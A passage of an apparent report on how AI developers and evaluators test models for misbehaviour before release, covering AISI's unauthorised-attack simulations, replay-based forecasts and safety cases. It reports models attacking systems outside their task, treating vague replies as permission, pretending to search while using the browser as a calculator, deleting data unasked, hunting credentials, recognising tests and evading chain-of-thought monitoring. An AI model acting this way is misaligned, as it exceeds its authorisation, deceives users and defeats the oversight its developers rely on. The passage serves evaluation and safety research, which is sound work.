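Offline tests have also stopped a release. In September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to the kind of unauthorised attack that AISI had observed in GPT-6 Astra.

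Developers can act on a failure in a test without knowing how often it would happen in use. But to approve a release, they need to know that failures in use will be rare, which is much harder to establish when the model can recognise tests.

AISI tested three models for such attacks in a simulation. It gave each model difficult hacking tasks, told it that earlier attempts had failed, and made internet access appear to be available by accident. Other language models simulated the results of every action, so no real system was at risk. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

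The rates depend heavily on the set-up. OpenAI's system card gives AISI's count for Astra as 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500. AISI had also switched off the safeguards designed to block such attacks and used automated messages in place of a human user. Astra often asked for permission, which a real user might have refused, but the automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval.

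One of OpenAI's own tests ranked the two newer models in the opposite order. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym exercises and added a target that the models were not supposed to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol attacked it in 55.4 per cent of cases and Astra never did. Both this test and AISI's were offline tests of whether a model would attack something outside its task. The models may respond differently to different opportunities to exceed their instructions, or Astra's training against cheating may have carried over better to OpenAI's test than to AISI's. These two results alone do not show which model would exceed its instructions more often in real use.

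Tests without safeguards can also exaggerate the danger of a released product. In another experiment with ExploitGym, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

A model may hide a skill during a test of ability, but if it succeeds without cheating or unintended help, it must have the skill. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which models had to take control of part of a well-defended simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none, but a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small, used no cloud services and had no staff to respond to an attack, so the models' success rate against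 real companies could be quite different.

AISI based its simulation of unauthorised attacks on incidents that had already happened. In its view, finding failures that no earlier model has shown is an urgent and unsolved problem.

### Tests built from recorded use

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real conversations between users and an earlier model. They remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after a message from the user and have the new model write the next reply. A grading model counts how often the replies contain each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool. These rates serve as forecasts that the developers can compare with the actual rates after release.

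GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of these replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. This makes q_test − q_use close to zero in the formula for evaluation awareness, so the rate measured in testing should be close to the rate in use, even for a model that behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. They compared their forecasts, made by replaying conversations, with forecasts based on deliberately difficult prompts. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and both methods applied, the replay forecasts got the direction of the change right in 12 of 13 cases, and the forecasts from difficult prompts did so in 7. The replay forecasts did less well when rates changed little. For GPT-5.4, they beat the assumption that the old rates would continue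 for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

The largest prediction error concerned GPT-5.4 using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the source of such errors, they also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through the same model. As with robots, the main problem was the simulator gap: the largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay software and the real product, not from changes in what people asked. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

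Agents that use tools are harder to replay because their actions change files and other systems. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools' responses, working from a copy of the original files. It replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks this way before releasing Astra. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If both models were flagged at the same rate, chance would typically produce a difference of about 10. Although the total number of flags fell, searches for passwords and other credentials became more frequent.

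The simulated tools may also have made the test easier to recognise. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original records.

Replaying conversations can still miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a million replays. The method also tests only one new reply per conversation, so it cannot show how users will adapt to the new model. Conversations with an older model also cannot cover requests that people will make only after they discover what the new one can do.

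### Restricted access, outside evaluators and safety cases

Developers can widen access in stages, as in the warehouse trials, to limit the harm from failures that tests miss. OpenAI required Astra to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, then restricted its use for a time before making it more widely available within the company. It also monitors all of the released model's tool use. However, it is unclear how much misbehaviour this monitoring catches, because Astra reveals less of its misbehaviour in its chain of thought than earlier models did and can sometimes evade monitoring when told to.

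Outside evaluators can find problems that a developer has missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) studied ChatGPT Agent before its release and tested its security afterwards. CAISI found two new weaknesses that could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using. It combined these with a method for hijacking the agent to build an attack that worked about half the time.

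Evaluators without access to a company's private records can replay public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private records. After an incident, evaluators need much more access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants evaluators to establish whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

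In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases as a condition for continuing training runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety cases usually concern deployment in a given context. A training run is a different context from a public release, and can itself be dangerous. The model mainly responsible for the July attack was for internal use only, and OpenAI's agents had first learned to exchange messages during training in May and June. A safety case for continuing such a run would need evidence that the barriers hold against many agents working together. If it also relied on good behaviour in tests, the developers would have to show that the model had not recognised the tests, or that recognising them had not changed its behaviour.
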